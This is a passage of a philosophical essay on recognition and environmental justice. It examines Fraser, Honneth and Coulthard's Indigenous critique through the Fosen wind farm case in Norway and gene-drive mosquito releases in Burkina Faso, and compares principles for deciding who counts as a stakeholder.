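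The three categories also overlap. Laws against same-sex marriage, one of Fraser's main examples of status subordination, plainly belong under law, but Van Uffelen and Santos Ayllón, following Honneth's later work, discuss gay marriage under love. They also concede that protection from violence could reasonably go under law instead of love. The overlap matters little for understanding a single dispute, but it makes it hard to count how often each category occurs.

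Their 2025 article is the most direct follow-up to the definition. They found the three categories too broad and too remote from energy policy for analysing interviews, so they subdivided them. Love, for example, now covers close relationships, bodily safety, and the social conditions that make such relationships possible. To test the new categories, one author coded a small set of interviews with the typology while the other looked for themes in the same interviews without it. They conclude that all three forms of recognition are relevant to energy. But they had chosen interviews in which people described being misrecognised, so the test can show only how well the typology sorts complaints, not which ones are justified.

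The word "adequate" in the definition leaves the same question open. In *Revisiting the energy justice framework* (2023), van Uffelen, Taebi and Pesch accept that the parts of the scheme are placeholders that need further moral content. In *Detecting energy injustices* (2025), van Uffelen and ten Caat return to Honneth for help with injustices that people do not openly protest. Pesch and van Uffelen (2026) write that there is no justice in the world, only inequalities that people consider unjust and that need to be overcome. They note that many studies of energy justice describe perceptions of injustice. This is a fair account of the research, but it gives policymakers no standard for judging what is unjust.

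### Whether recognition is redundant

"Recognition" meant inclusion in 75 papers and fair shares in 42, so the term may be redundant. Liberal theorists had already suggested this. David Miller argued that respect for people as equals is a precondition of fair distribution and part of fair procedure, so it doesn't need a separate category. Andrew Dobson, who wrote about justice and environmental sustainability, held that "all justice is distributive".

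Schlosberg replies that theorists cannot both assume recognition and treat it as something to distribute. But Rawls can assume that everyone has equal worth and still ask how to distribute the social bases of self-respect. Schlosberg also says that a fair distribution will never come about in practice without recognition. He may be right, but that would make recognition a means to fair shares. His best reply is that much misrecognition happens in social and cultural life, outside the institutions a state controls.

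A better test is to imagine that the distribution and the procedures were fair, and ask whether any complaint would remain. The Tanzanian villagers might have little left to complain about. If they had received full compensation for the firewood and grazing they lost, and could have refused the project, most of what Benjaminsen and colleagues describe would not have happened. Recognition helps explain why nobody in Norway noticed the problem, but the wrong itself was mainly distributive and procedural.

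Recognition is harder to reduce to procedure in the case of the San people of southern Africa. Martin and colleagues report that, to negotiate a share of the benefits from a plant called Hoodia, the San had to follow rules of fair procedure that came from Western representative democracy. They were included, but on terms that others had set. A defender of procedural justice could reasonably reply that such a procedure was never fair. But then a fair procedure has to take account of whose idea of fairness it uses, which is a question about recognition.

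The Twa's situation is the best evidence that recognition is a separate matter. A Twa community near one of the forests where the Twa used to live received "traditional" costumes so that they could earn money dancing for tourists. They welcomed the income because they had few alternatives. But some said they would rather have help with their low status and daily discrimination, such as training to work and to manage their own money and cooperatives. Higher fees for dancing would not meet that request, and neither would a seat on the park's board if the other members still treated them as inferior. The remedy would have to change how other Rwandans treat the Twa, which a share of the park's revenue cannot do, even though a distributive theorist could still call the problem an unequal distribution of status.

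## Indigenous objections to being recognised by the state

The Twa wanted other Rwandans to stop treating them as inferior. Many Indigenous peoples also demand to govern themselves, as they did before the states around them existed, and equal treatment as citizens would not give them this. Since the 1970s several states have responded by recognising Indigenous rights to land, culture and some self-government. Some Indigenous thinkers argue that such recognition helps keep their peoples in a colonial relationship.

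### Tribes as governments

Ranco, O'Neill and colleagues (2011) argue in *Environmental Justice, American Indians And The Cultural Dilemma* that environmental justice for American Indian tribes cannot be considered apart from their status as sovereign governments. The residents of Warren County wanted an equal say in North Carolina's decisions, whereas a tribe in a similar dispute may claim that the decision belongs to its own government. If an agency puts the tribe on an advisory committee alongside business groups and local clubs, the tribe's members get a voice, but the agency is wrongly treating the tribe as an interest group rather than a government.

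Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, argues in *The Recognition Dimensions Of Environmental Justice In Indian Country* (2011) that theories of environmental justice which include recognition are best suited to judging relations between governments, tribal institutions and the provision of funds. Funding shows why it is not enough to consider distribution alone. We can use a distributive theory to judge whether a tribe gets as much money per head for testing its water as a county does, but it is harder to use one to address whether the tribe may set its own standard for clean water or has to spend the money on a programme that a federal agency designed.

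Whyte also names three difficulties. Tribes' situations differ so much that a general rule for recognising them may fit few of them. People disagree about what counts as traditional, so an agency that wants to respect a tribe's traditions has to choose whose version to believe. Tribal governments also sometimes make decisions that environmentalists and environmental justice activists dislike. An agency that defers to a tribe only when the tribe turns down a coal mine does not respect it as a government.

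Fraser's categories explain part of the Indigenous objection to state recognition. *It is Laced With Faults* uses them to analyse what American Indians said while the federal government was planning a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, and finds both material and cultural obstacles to wider public participation. Removing those obstacles would help American Indians take part as members of the public, but it would not settle whether a tribe could refuse the repository.

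In later work Whyte describes the injustice as a loss of collective power. *Indigenous Food Systems, Environmental Justice, and Settler-Industrial States* (2015) treats it as interference with a people's capacity to decide for itself how to adapt to large forces such as climate change. For example, a people that once moved its camps to follow the fish can no longer do so once a government has fixed the boundaries of its reservation. Whyte goes further in *Indigenous Experience, Environmental Justice and Settler Colonialism*, arguing that settler colonialism, in which newcomers come to stay and replace the existing society with their own, is itself an environmental injustice because it destroys the conditions in which Indigenous people can live by their responsibilities to one another and to other species.

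### Coulthard's argument

Glen Coulthard, a political scientist and member of the Yellowknives Dene First Nation in northern Canada, makes a fuller case against seeking recognition from the state. He set it out in *Subjects of Empire* (2007) and extended it in *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014).

Coulthard starts with a change in Canadian policy. For most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, Canada excluded Indigenous peoples or forced them to assimilate, for example through residential schools. In 1969 the government proposed to abolish the separate legal status of First Nations, but they resisted so strongly that it shelved the plan in 1971. Two years later, in the *Calder* case, the Nisga'a people narrowly lost a claim to their land in British Columbia. But six of the judges agreed that the Nisga'a had held rights to it before Europeans came, and the government ended its 52-year refusal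 to consider such claims. The constitution of 1982 then recognised "existing aboriginal and treaty rights". Coulthard thinks these changes altered the method of colonial rule but not its purpose, which was access to land.

His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A settler state stands on land taken from Indigenous peoples and depends on continued access to it.
2. Recognition makes both parties free only if each needs it from the other, and the state does not need it from Indigenous peoples.
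3. The state can therefore set the terms and act as judge, and it accepts only claims that leave its authority and its access to land intact.
4. People who have to make their claims in these terms gradually adopt them as their own and come to want what the state offers.
5. Recognition by the state therefore leaves the taking of land in place and weakens resistance to it.

Coulthard draws on Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who later supported Algeria's war of independence, for the claims about mutual need and about what people come to want. In *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), Fanon objected that a colonial master, unlike the master in Hegel's account, is not troubled by how little his slave's recognition is worth, because he wants "not recognition but work" from the slave. Coulthard emphasises land more, because after the fur trade Canada needed Indigenous territory much more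 than Indigenous labour.

Fanon also thought that freedom handed down by a master changes little in the people who receive it, because they now live by values they did not create, which he called "white liberty and white justice". He knew how strongly colonised people can absorb others' view of them. When a white child in Paris pointed at him and cried out in fear, he found himself going through the child's prejudices as if they were facts about him. Taylor cites Fanon to support the idea that demeaning images do damage, and concludes that states should recognise minorities. Coulthard accepts that these images do damage, but points out that Fanon concluded instead that the economic and psychological sides of colonialism had to be fought separately, and that success on one side would not guarantee success on the other.

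The evidence is strongest for the claim that the state still judges Indigenous claims. In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada held that governments may infringe Aboriginal rights for a "compelling and substantial" purpose. Its examples included forestry, mining, hydroelectric power and the settlement of "foreign populations". Rights that can be overridden for such purposes offer weak protection against a colonial state. Coulthard adds that Canadian courts have protected certain cultural practices but have never questioned how the Crown came to have sovereignty over Indigenous peoples.

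The premise that the state needs only land, labour and resources from Indigenous peoples is less certain. Canadian governments have gone to some trouble to get Indigenous signatures on treaties, which gives Indigenous peoples a little leverage. This weakens the premise but does not refute it, because wanting a signature on a land deal is much less than needing recognition from an equal.

The claim about what people come to want is the least secure. Coulthard relies partly on the Mohawk political scientist Taiaiake Alfred, who argues that court cases and business ventures have produced Aboriginal elites who think of themselves in the state's legal terms or care more about profit than about their obligations to the land. Coulthard also cites his own people, the Dene, who demanded recognition as a nation in 1975 as part of a radical programme of political and economic change. He thinks that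 decades of land claims and development deals have partly separated their cultural demands from that programme. He may be right, but people can also accept a settlement as the best they can get and still think it unjust. Four decades of recognition did not prevent Idle No More, the protest movement that began in Canada in 2012 against a law weakening treaty rights and the protection of waterways.

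### Collective self-recognition

Coulthard concludes that Indigenous peoples should "turn away" from the state as the source of their freedom and worth, and instead recognise themselves collectively, by reviving and rethinking their own traditions and by direct action. For instance, a community that resumes hunting across its territory practises its own rules about sharing and restraint without waiting for state approval.

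Coulthard uses the phrase *grounded normativity* for the ethical guidance that people get from land-based practices and long experience of a place. In his view, they learn from the land how to live with one another and with other species without domination. If a government returned a territory as a commercial asset, on condition that its owners develop it, they would have the land itself but might lose the relationship that made it matter. Figueroa's idea of environmental identity is similar, though Coulthard's conclusion is more political.

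Coulthard departs from Fanon in two ways. Fanon came to think that violence would free colonised people from their sense of inferiority. Coulthard says Fanon overrated violence, since many Algerians have arguably still not recovered from their war of independence. Fanon also valued the revival of African culture mainly as a step towards liberation, whereas Coulthard sees Indigenous cultural practices as a permanent part of the goal.

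Rogers's history of enslaved Black Americans supports the psychological side of this proposal, because they too built a sense of their own dignity without any recognition from the law. It gives less support to the political side, because self-respect did not end slavery. The state may also keep sending surveyors to the land of a people that has turned away from it. Coulthard's answer is direct action, and he warns against relying *too heavily* on the state, which leaves room for some dealings with it.

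A harder problem is who decides what a people's tradition is. Coulthard admits that Fanon and the Dene activists he admires paid too little attention to the subordination of women. Feminist critics had shown how fixed ideas of Indigenous culture, together with sexist rules in Canada's Indian Act, shaped the campaign for a constitutional right to self-government. Fraser likewise worries about movements that treat a group's identity as fixed. Coulthard objects when outsiders use such criticism to judge Indigenous claims without also questioning the colonial state's authority. His objection is fair, but it leaves open where a Dene woman who disagrees with her own leaders should take her case.

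### How far the argument reaches Honneth and Fraser

Coulthard's argument mainly targets Taylor and fits him best, because Taylor writes of recognition as something a state grants. Taylor suggests, for example, a form of Indigenous self-government that might have less power than a Canadian province.

One of Coulthard's two objections to Fraser is that she treats the settler state as a legitimate framework in which Indigenous peoples might be included more fairly. In her debate with Honneth, Fraser concedes that her model may be less suited to disputes over how sovereignty is divided, and says she designed it for "polyethnic" countries such as the United States. Coulthard replies that the United States took its territory from self-governing Indigenous nations, so it is multinational in much the same way as Canada. The legal status of American Indian tribes is good evidence for his view.

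His other objection is that Fraser leaves out psychology. Even if colonial institutions cause people's sense of inferiority, that feeling can become self-sustaining and outlast the institutions. This objection is weaker, because Fraser can count such damage as an obstacle to parity whenever it keeps people from taking part.

Honneth's theory is much stronger on psychology than on the state. He and Fanon both think that other people's contempt can injure a person's relation to himself. But Honneth's account of legal respect assumes a single body of law for all citizens. By his criterion of inclusion, Canada's 1969 plan looks progressive, because it would have given members of First Nations the same legal status as everyone else. The National Indian Brotherhood said that accepting it would make them partners in "cultural genocide". Honneth could reply that, by his other measure of progress,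 the plan would have recognised less about the people it included. But that measure concerns aspects of individual personality, and the Dene were claiming to be a nation.

### Whether parity can serve decolonisation

Fraser's best reply is that her standard of participatory parity does not require anyone to accept the state as it is. If one party to a land claim writes the rules and judges the result, the other party lacks parity. Her transformative remedies would also favour returning land and authority rather than paying compensation for their loss. Coulthard himself uses her distinction between affirmative and transformative remedies to describe what the Dene movement lost.

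Elliott (2016), in *Participatory Parity and Indigenous Decolonization Struggles*, examines the limits of this reply. He observes that people in settler countries publicly debate whether the state should recognise Indigenous peoples, but hardly anyone asks whether Indigenous peoples recognise the state. Parity can express this objection to one-way recognition very well, since it describes a difference in standing between two parties who supposedly deal with each other as equals.

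Elliott sees a problem with how Fraser decides who counts. Under Fraser's *all-subjected principle*, everyone subject to a governance structure is a subject of justice in relation to it. The principle can show whether existing structures leave anyone out, but it does not address how those structures came to rule the people under them, which many Indigenous critics want to discuss. These critics often object to having been included in a political community where others greatly outnumber them. Extending that community to more of the people the state governs could further reduce Indigenous peoples' share of the political voice.

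Elliott points out that this criticism can itself be put in terms of parity, because a rule for deciding who counts is unfair if it ignores the interests of some of the people it covers. But he is uneasy that parity can accommodate the criticism. Parity comes from Western political thought, and the more complaints can be expressed in its terms, the stronger the case for treating it as the standard everyone must use. An Indigenous people could then object to that standard only by using it. He concludes that parity's value for decolonisation is ambiguous, and that its main benefit may be to make this uncertainty explicit.

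The Western origin of an idea is a weak argument against it. Coulthard himself draws on Marx and bases part of his case on a reading of Hegel. It matters more who applies the idea, and to whom. For example, parity might require a nation governed by hereditary chiefs to change how it chooses leaders. This is a debate within the nation if its own members argue for the change, but if a Canadian judge does, the state is again deciding which Indigenous institutions are acceptable.

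Decolonial critics have a similar complaint about environmental justice theory in general. Lina Álvarez and Brendan Coolsaet, drawing on Latin American thinkers, argued in 2020 that a framework built largely on Western ideas of justice can reproduce colonial dominance when scholars apply it uncritically in the global South. The San's negotiations over Hoodia, which followed other people's rules of fair procedure, are the kind of case they have in mind. Johnson and Mishra, in a textbook chapter, cite a more concrete test, Eve Tuck and Wayne Yang's definition of decolonisation as "the repatriation of Indigenous land and life". By this definition, better hearings and more respectful officials do not amount to decolonisation if the land is not returned. The definition is clear, but on its own it does not say what should happen to the other people who now live there.

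### The Fosen wind farms

A dispute in Norway allows a comparison of these views because the Indigenous side won in the state's highest court. The Sámi are the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and neighbouring parts of Finland and Russia. On the Fosen peninsula, two groups of Sámi herders, called siidas, may keep up to 2,100 reindeer between them. In 2010 the Norwegian authorities licensed wind farms on their winter pastures at Storheia and Roan. The herders appealed, but the energy ministry upheld the licences in 2013. The developers got permission to start early and had 151 turbines running before the court case ended.

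In 2020 an appeal court found that the herders had in practice lost the late winter pastures at Storheia and in the eastern part of Roan, and that the wind farms threatened the existence of reindeer herding on Fosen. It still upheld the licences and awarded each siida about 44.6 million kroner, much of it for winter feeding. The court concluded, with some doubt, that this compensation would allow herding to continue.

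In *HR-2021-1975-S* (2021), all eleven justices of the Supreme Court of Norway rejected the appeal court's plan to keep half the herd in a fairly small enclosure for about 90 days each winter. They applied Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which says that members of minorities must not be denied the right to enjoy their own culture together with others in their group. Herding is a livelihood, but it also sustains South Sámi culture and language. The court held that a project violates the right if it has a "substantive, negative impact" on people's ability to enjoy their culture, and that the two projects did. Nobody had tried the appeal court's plan in Norway, and the justices thought it too uncertain to justify upholding the licences, which they declared invalid.

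The developer argued that the Supreme Court of Norway should weigh the herders' interests against the project's purpose. The court refused, because a minority's protection would be worthless if the majority could override it by pointing to its own needs. It said climate policy might count if it involved another basic right, such as the right to a healthy environment, but the state could have built wind power at sites that did less harm to herding. The court also accepted that officials had consulted the herders closely and made some changes at their request, but held that consultation cannot justify a project whose effects are serious enough.

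The Fosen judgment was the first time Sámi parties had won a Supreme Court case about a development project on human rights grounds, according to the Norwegian National Human Rights Institution's *About the wind farms on Fosen and the Supreme Court judgment*. But the court did not order anyone to take the turbines down, and they kept running. It also saw no reason to consider the Sámi right to self-determination. In February 2023, 500 days after the judgment, Sámi activists occupied the energy ministry, and the government apologised to the herders the following week. The southern siida reached an agreement with its wind farm's owner in December 2023, and the northern siida followed in March 2024. The agreements left the turbines in place and gave the herders yearly payments, a promise of additional winter pasture and a say over whether the wind farms may continue when their licences run out.

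Coulthard could read the case as confirming his argument in almost every detail. A state court decided how much damage to a culture is too much, the herders had to present themselves as a cultural minority, and the wind farms remained on their pastures. The herders eventually signed an agreement, but this does not show that they thought the result was just, because the turbines were already standing when they negotiated.

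However, his argument does not predict the Norwegian judgment. The Canadian court in *Delgamuukw* allowed governments to override Aboriginal rights for the sake of hydroelectric power, while the Norwegian court refused to let a comparable purpose count against Sámi rights. State recognition can evidently give people something to bargain with. Coulthard and Fanon could fairly answer that the judgment alone did not move the government, which apologised only after people occupied a ministry. The herders seem to have needed both the legal right and the protest.

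Honneth would probably value the judgment more than the agreements, because it established that the herders could claim protection as a right, however much the majority stood to gain. Fraser would ask whether the herders can now deal with the developers and the ministry as peers. Money and replacement pasture are affirmative remedies, because they compensate for a loss without changing how Norway chooses sites. The say over renewal is closer to a transformative remedy, because it changes who decides, but it comes only after decades of operation. It would have made more difference if the authorities had made the developers wait for the courts, because the same judgment would then have kept the turbines off the pastures.

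## Who counts as a stakeholder in a decision about technology

A stakeholder is anyone whose interests or voice a decision-maker is supposed to take into account, regardless of how much say they have in the decision. Norwegian officials consulted the Sámi herders on Fosen closely and then licensed the wind farms anyway, yet they could truthfully have called the herders stakeholders.

### Three questions behind one word

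Calling someone a stakeholder can mean that their interests count, that they may speak, or that they share in the decision. When scientists propose to release modified mosquitoes near the home of a baby at risk of malaria, she has a great deal at stake but cannot speak at a meeting. A visiting entomologist may speak there even though the mosquitoes will never come near him, and the official who signs the permit may have nothing personally at stake.

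Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A baby's interests should count as much as an adult's, but that does not mean babies should vote on permits. A public hearing lets people speak but leaves officials free to ignore what they say, and a company can likewise invite comments on the design of an AI system and then ignore them.

The word "stakeholder" became common through business management. R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) defines a stakeholder as any group or individual who can affect a firm's pursuit of its objectives or is affected by it. This definition covers both a saboteur and a neighbour whose well the firm has poisoned. It helps managers anticipate trouble, but it includes people who have no moral claim on the firm.

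In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997), Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that managers pay more attention to stakeholders who have more of three attributes: power over the firm, a legitimate relationship with it, and an urgent claim. People with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power are "dependent" stakeholders, who need a powerful ally. One of the paper's examples is the people who lived around Prince William Sound in Alaska after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The theory may well describe managers accurately, but it would be a perverse rule for deciding who ought to count, because people whom an injustice has left powerless would then count for less.

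Fraser's stricter term, *subject of justice*, means someone entitled to consideration in a given matter of justice, whether or not the decision-maker needs their cooperation or fears their anger. The residents of Warren County were subjects of justice in relation to North Carolina's landfill even before they lay down in front of the trucks.

### Representation and misframing

Fraser's theory originally had two dimensions, distribution and recognition. *Re-framing Justice in a Globalizing World* (Fraser, 2005) added a third, *representation*, which concerns who belongs to a political community and the rules by which its members argue and decide. The corresponding injustice, misrepresentation, can happen to people who are neither poor nor despised, such as a minority that the voting rules always shut out.

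At the *ordinary-political* level, misrepresentation means that a community's rules deny some of its own members the chance to take part as peers. Federal law on PCBs put Warren County's residents in this position.

The *meta-political* level concerns the boundaries between communities. *Misframing* happens when a boundary wrongly shuts some people out of making claims at all. Fraser's main example is the global poor. The system of separate states directs their claims to their own governments, which are often weak, and so protects foreign investors, creditors and the bodies that write the rules of world trade. Even a villager with full rights in her own country may have no way to press a claim against a neighbouring country's agency that is about to change her surroundings. In the 2005 essay, Fraser also describes meta-political misrepresentation, in which states and elites keep the power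 to draw these boundaries to themselves.

The two levels need different remedies. Reserving more seats for villagers on a licensing committee may correct ordinary misrepresentation, but it does nothing about misframing if only citizens can hold the seats.

### Four rules for who counts

To decide when a boundary is unjust, we need a rule about who should be inside it. Fraser compares four such rules in her 2008 essay *Abnormal Justice* and discusses them more fully in *Disputing the Subject of Justice* (2009), a lecture given in Beijing.

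The *membership principle* counts people who belong to the same political community. Some defenders, such as David Miller, mean a nation with a shared history and culture, while others, such as Thomas Nagel, mean the citizens of a state. Nagel argues that a state coerces its members in their own name, that this creates a political relationship they do not have with foreigners, and that duties of justice exist only within such a relationship. Fraser grants that the principle rests on a real social relation and fits existing institutions and loyalties. But she objects that it settles the question in advance, because if justice stops at the border by definition, a foreigner cannot argue that the border leaves her out unfairly.

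The *humanity principle*, which Fraser calls humanism, counts everyone who has the features that matter about human beings, such as autonomy, language or the capacity to suffer. Under this principle, a nation cannot ignore outsiders. But it gives everyone standing in every matter, regardless of how people are related to one another. Fraser detects "an unmistakable whiff of authoritarianism" in this, as well as a historical affinity with imperialism. She cites the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who observed that people usually appeal to their bare humanity when they have no stronger claim left. A village whose river a mining company has poisoned has a stronger claim if it appeals to the poisoning rather than to its residents' humanity.

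These are good reasons not to let the whole world vote on what happens in one village, but weaker reasons not to count everybody's interests. A child's death from malaria matters even if no institution connects her to the people who could have prevented it, and saying so gives nobody a right to run her country. Fraser might call this a moral concern rather than one of justice, but she also thinks the line between the two is open to political debate.

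The *all-affected principle* counts everyone whom a decision or process affects. Its defenders include Young and the philosophers Peter Singer and Thomas Pogge. Who is included depends on the problem, so river pollution brings in everyone downstream, whatever their nationality. Fraser objects that almost everything affects almost everyone to some degree (the "butterfly effect"), so the principle ends up including the whole world. She also objects that it leaves the decision about whom to include to social scientists, as if "who is affected" were simply a fact.

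A threshold, such as counting only serious effects on people's health, livelihood or home, would answer the first objection. Somebody would still have to choose the threshold and could not derive it from science, which is Fraser's second point. But a hydrologist has to say where the water goes, and Fraser accepts that such knowledge is relevant.

Fraser's own proposal is the *all-subjected principle*, which counts everyone subject to a structure of governance, meaning a body or arrangement that sets enforceable ground rules for how people interact. These include states, the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Health Organization (WHO). People do not have to be official members to count. In Fraser's example, Africans shut out of the global economy by its rules still count in relation to those rules. Because everyone lives under several sets of rules at once,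 some local and some global, who counts can vary with the issue.

Fraser concedes that everything depends on how one interprets "subjection". Applying her all-subjected principle therefore requires a judgement that is neither purely factual nor obvious, much as applying the all-affected principle requires a threshold. In the same essay, she uses the principle to decide both who deserves equal consideration and who is entitled to take part as a peer with whom, and a single rule may not be right for both questions.

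### How Fraser changed her mind

In 2005 Fraser still called the all-affected principle "the most promising candidate so far", but she rejected it three years later. In a note to *Abnormal Justice*, she explains that she had already known about the butterfly effect and the risk of leaving the matter to experts, but had come to think these difficulties serious enough to warrant this.

Fraser's shift from the all-affected principle to the all-subjected principle is smaller than it looks. Her 2005 version of the all-affected principle counted people affected by a particular structure or institution, who were united by a shared framework that set the ground rules of their interaction. The all-subjected principle keeps that idea almost word for word. The all-affected principle she criticizes in 2008 is broader than the one she had defended, because it counts anyone caught in a network of causal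 relationships.

In 2005 Fraser described environmentalists and Indigenous peoples using the all-affected principle to make claims against distant powers that harmed them. Her later rule is a loss for these groups, because it allows such claims only if those powers also govern them.

### Honneth and the widening of recognition

Honneth has no rule about boundaries. Thompson (2013) observes in *Recognition Beyond the State* that Honneth has shown little interest in global justice and writes almost exclusively about principles already built into the institutions of rich capitalist countries. An answer to who counts can still be reconstructed from Honneth's criterion of inclusion, which says that progress occurs when more people enter existing relations of recognition.

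Suppose an agency asks the villagers around a release site for their agreement because it regards them as capable of judging risks to their own lives. It has the same reason to ask the people in the next village, across a border, because they are just as capable. This argument has an advantage over Fraser's because the people in the second village do not have to prove that the agency governs them. They only have to point to a principle that the agency already applies, as women did when they demanded the vote.

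However, the criterion supports including more people but sets no limit. Once the second village is included, a third can use the same argument. Honneth also does not say whether the newcomers should get a hearing, a vote or a veto. Inclusion can be unwelcome, as Canada's 1969 plan was to First Nations. And the two villages lack the shared legal order that his account of legal respect assumes.

Honneth's other forms of recognition change when applied across borders. Thompson argues that care cannot stay personal on a global scale, because nobody can be attentive to millions of strangers, so it becomes a principle that everyone's basic needs should be met. He also suggests that participatory parity matters most where it significantly improves people's chances of self-realisation, so it matters more in government than in a sports club. The same test could give the all-affected principle the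 threshold it lacks. A disease that kills children would meet that threshold, but a tiny change in the price of insecticide would not. Fraser would object that this makes justice depend on a particular idea of a good life.

### A gene-drive release near a border

A mosquito that carries one copy of a gene normally passes it to about half of its offspring. A *gene drive* is a genetic modification that raises this share to more than 90%, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026). Most designs cut the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap.

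If 1% of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population carry a modification that neither helps nor harms the insects, the share stays at about 1% under ordinary inheritance. If a gene drive instead causes mosquitoes with one copy to pass it to 95% of their offspring, and they mate at random, the share rises to 1.9% after one generation, 22% after five and about 95% after nine. Real drives would probably spread more slowly, because they can weaken the insects and resistance can evolve. Scientists could use a drive to reduce the number of mosquitoes or to stop them from carrying the malaria parasite. Either way, the modification would spread wherever the mosquitoes mate, including across borders.

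Suppose country A plans a release five kilometres from its border with country B. The table shows who counts in A's decision under each rule.

| Person | Membership | Humanity | All-affected | All-subjected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen of A living beside the site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Citizen of B working on a farm beside the site | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, because she lives under A's laws |
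| Citizen of A in a highland city without malaria | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes |
| Villager just across the border in B | No | Yes | Yes | Only if a shared body or treaty governs the release |
| Resident of a distant country without malaria | No | Yes | Only by the butterfly effect | Only in relation to worldwide rules |

The villager in B is the hardest case. If 3,000 people in A and 5,000 in B live within ten kilometres of the site, an agency that follows the membership principle will consult only the 3,000 in A, fewer than half of those nearby.

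The all-affected principle includes the villager, but it also includes people who would suffer if the release did not go ahead. The African Union's member states had 270 million malaria cases in 2024, 96% of the world total, according to a progress report cited in Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026). If each village had a veto, a single village could block a release that might save many lives far away. In a simple majority vote, millions of people with little exposure to the risks could outvote the villages that would bear them first. So the principle identifies who has a claim, but not how much say they should have.

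Whether the all-subjected principle includes the villager depends on institutions that are only partly in place. The Cartagena Protocol, a United Nations treaty, covers the movement of living modified organisms between countries. Its parties met in October 2026 as part of a conference that adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of such organisms (the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026)). A West African programme already brings together health, biosafety and environmental regulators from several countries, according to an article from the global health agency Unitaid. In May 2026, about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra to work on a regional plan for governing genetic methods of disease control (WHO's *African countries chart path for safe use of emerging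 genetic technologies* (2026)).

These bodies could give the villager standing, but mostly through officials and experts who speak for her country, which does not guarantee her a say. After an African Union panel named gene-drive mosquitoes a promising option in 2018, critics complained on the campaign site GMWatch that there had been no public debate. In Fraser's terms, the African Union may have corrected some misframing but left ordinary misrepresentation in place.

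### What happened in Burkina Faso

The best-known field programme in Africa belongs to Target Malaria, an international non-profit research project that receives money from the Gates Foundation. It hopes eventually to use gene drives, but the mosquitoes it released in Burkina Faso did not carry one. In July 2019 its researchers released sterile male mosquitoes in the village of Bana, with permission from the national authorities and the village's agreement. This was the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa, according to *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*.

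In July 2025 two national agencies in Burkina Faso approved a release of male mosquitoes modified to father almost only sons. Target Malaria (2025) reports that an ethics committee also approved the release and that the communities at the field sites agreed to it. On 11 August the researchers released about 16,000 of the mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan. Kupferschmidt (2025) writes in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* that a week later police raided the project's partner institute, sealed its laboratories and searched staff's pockets for mosquitoes. On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project, and the government sent a team to spray the village with insecticide.

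The ministry gave no reasons (Patinvoh, *Burkina*, 2025). A Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release (APAnews, *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*, 2025). AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes Target Malaria as the latest non-governmental organisation to come under pressure from the country's military rulers.

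The four rules hardly differ here because no border was at issue, and the villagers near the site counted under all of them. The difficulty was that being able to speak gave the villagers only limited power to decide. The release required their agreement, but that agreement gave them no power over what happened afterwards, and unless the ministry consulted them privately, they had no part in the decision to stop. Under the membership principle, the people of Burkina Faso count, but the principle does not settle whether a military government represents them better than the villages or the coalition do.

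The government could still have had a legitimate complaint about foreign influence. Kerner (2010), in *"Scales of Justice" and the Challenges of Global Governmentality*, objects that Fraser thinks too much about who gets access to public debate and too little about how money shapes what people say there. Several of Kerner's friends who worked for peasants' organisations in Guatemala found themselves serving as gender officers. They had nothing against feminism, but knew the task came from foreign donors who paid for much of the budget. In Burkina Faso, the villagers could accept or refuse a release of modified mosquitoes, but they probably had much less say over whether a foundation's money should go to the mosquitoes or to something else.

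Young children had the most at stake, and they could not have taken part in any case. Burkina Faso recorded just under 2,000 malaria deaths in 2025, around 1,300 of them among children under five, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). The total was around 3,500 the year before. Deaths fell without modified mosquitoes, which makes the government's decision look less harmful, although it does not show what a gene drive might have added.

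Other programmes are at earlier stages. In Uganda, Target Malaria works with strains that have no gene drive and plans no releases at present (Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*). In Tanzania, the Ifakara Health Institute's Transmission Zero project aims to produce gene-drive mosquitoes that cannot transmit the malaria parasite (allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026)). If either programme leads to a gene-drive release, people in neighbouring countries will be in the position of the villager in B.

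### People harmed by those who do not govern them

If subjection means living under somebody's rules, the all-subjected principle excludes people who are affected by a decision but not governed by the agency that makes it. For example, country A's biosafety agency makes no rules for villagers in country B, although its permit may change the mosquitoes that bite them. The principle gives people standing only through a governance structure, so the problem is worst where few rules exist. Many African countries lack specific policies or legal mechanisms for approving gene drives, according to The Star's *Create legal path for gene drive mosquitoes, experts say* (2025). Solar geoengineering raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it could change the weather in countries that never agreed to it.

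Fraser could reply that she understands subjection broadly, to include the coercive power of bodies other than states. On that reading, the researchers and their funders may govern the villagers in B. But releasing mosquitoes does not make an enforceable rule. If every serious effect counts as governing, the all-subjected principle no longer differs from the all-affected principle.

Her better reply is that the villagers in B are certainly subject to the ground rules of the state system, which largely let each government decide what happens on its own territory and give foreigners little say. This is convincing and fits what Fraser says about misframing, but everyone on earth is subject to the same rules, so a resident of Norway would have as much standing as the people five kilometres from the release. To explain why the villagers have a stronger claim, we have to say that the mosquitoes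 will reach them, which is a claim about effects.

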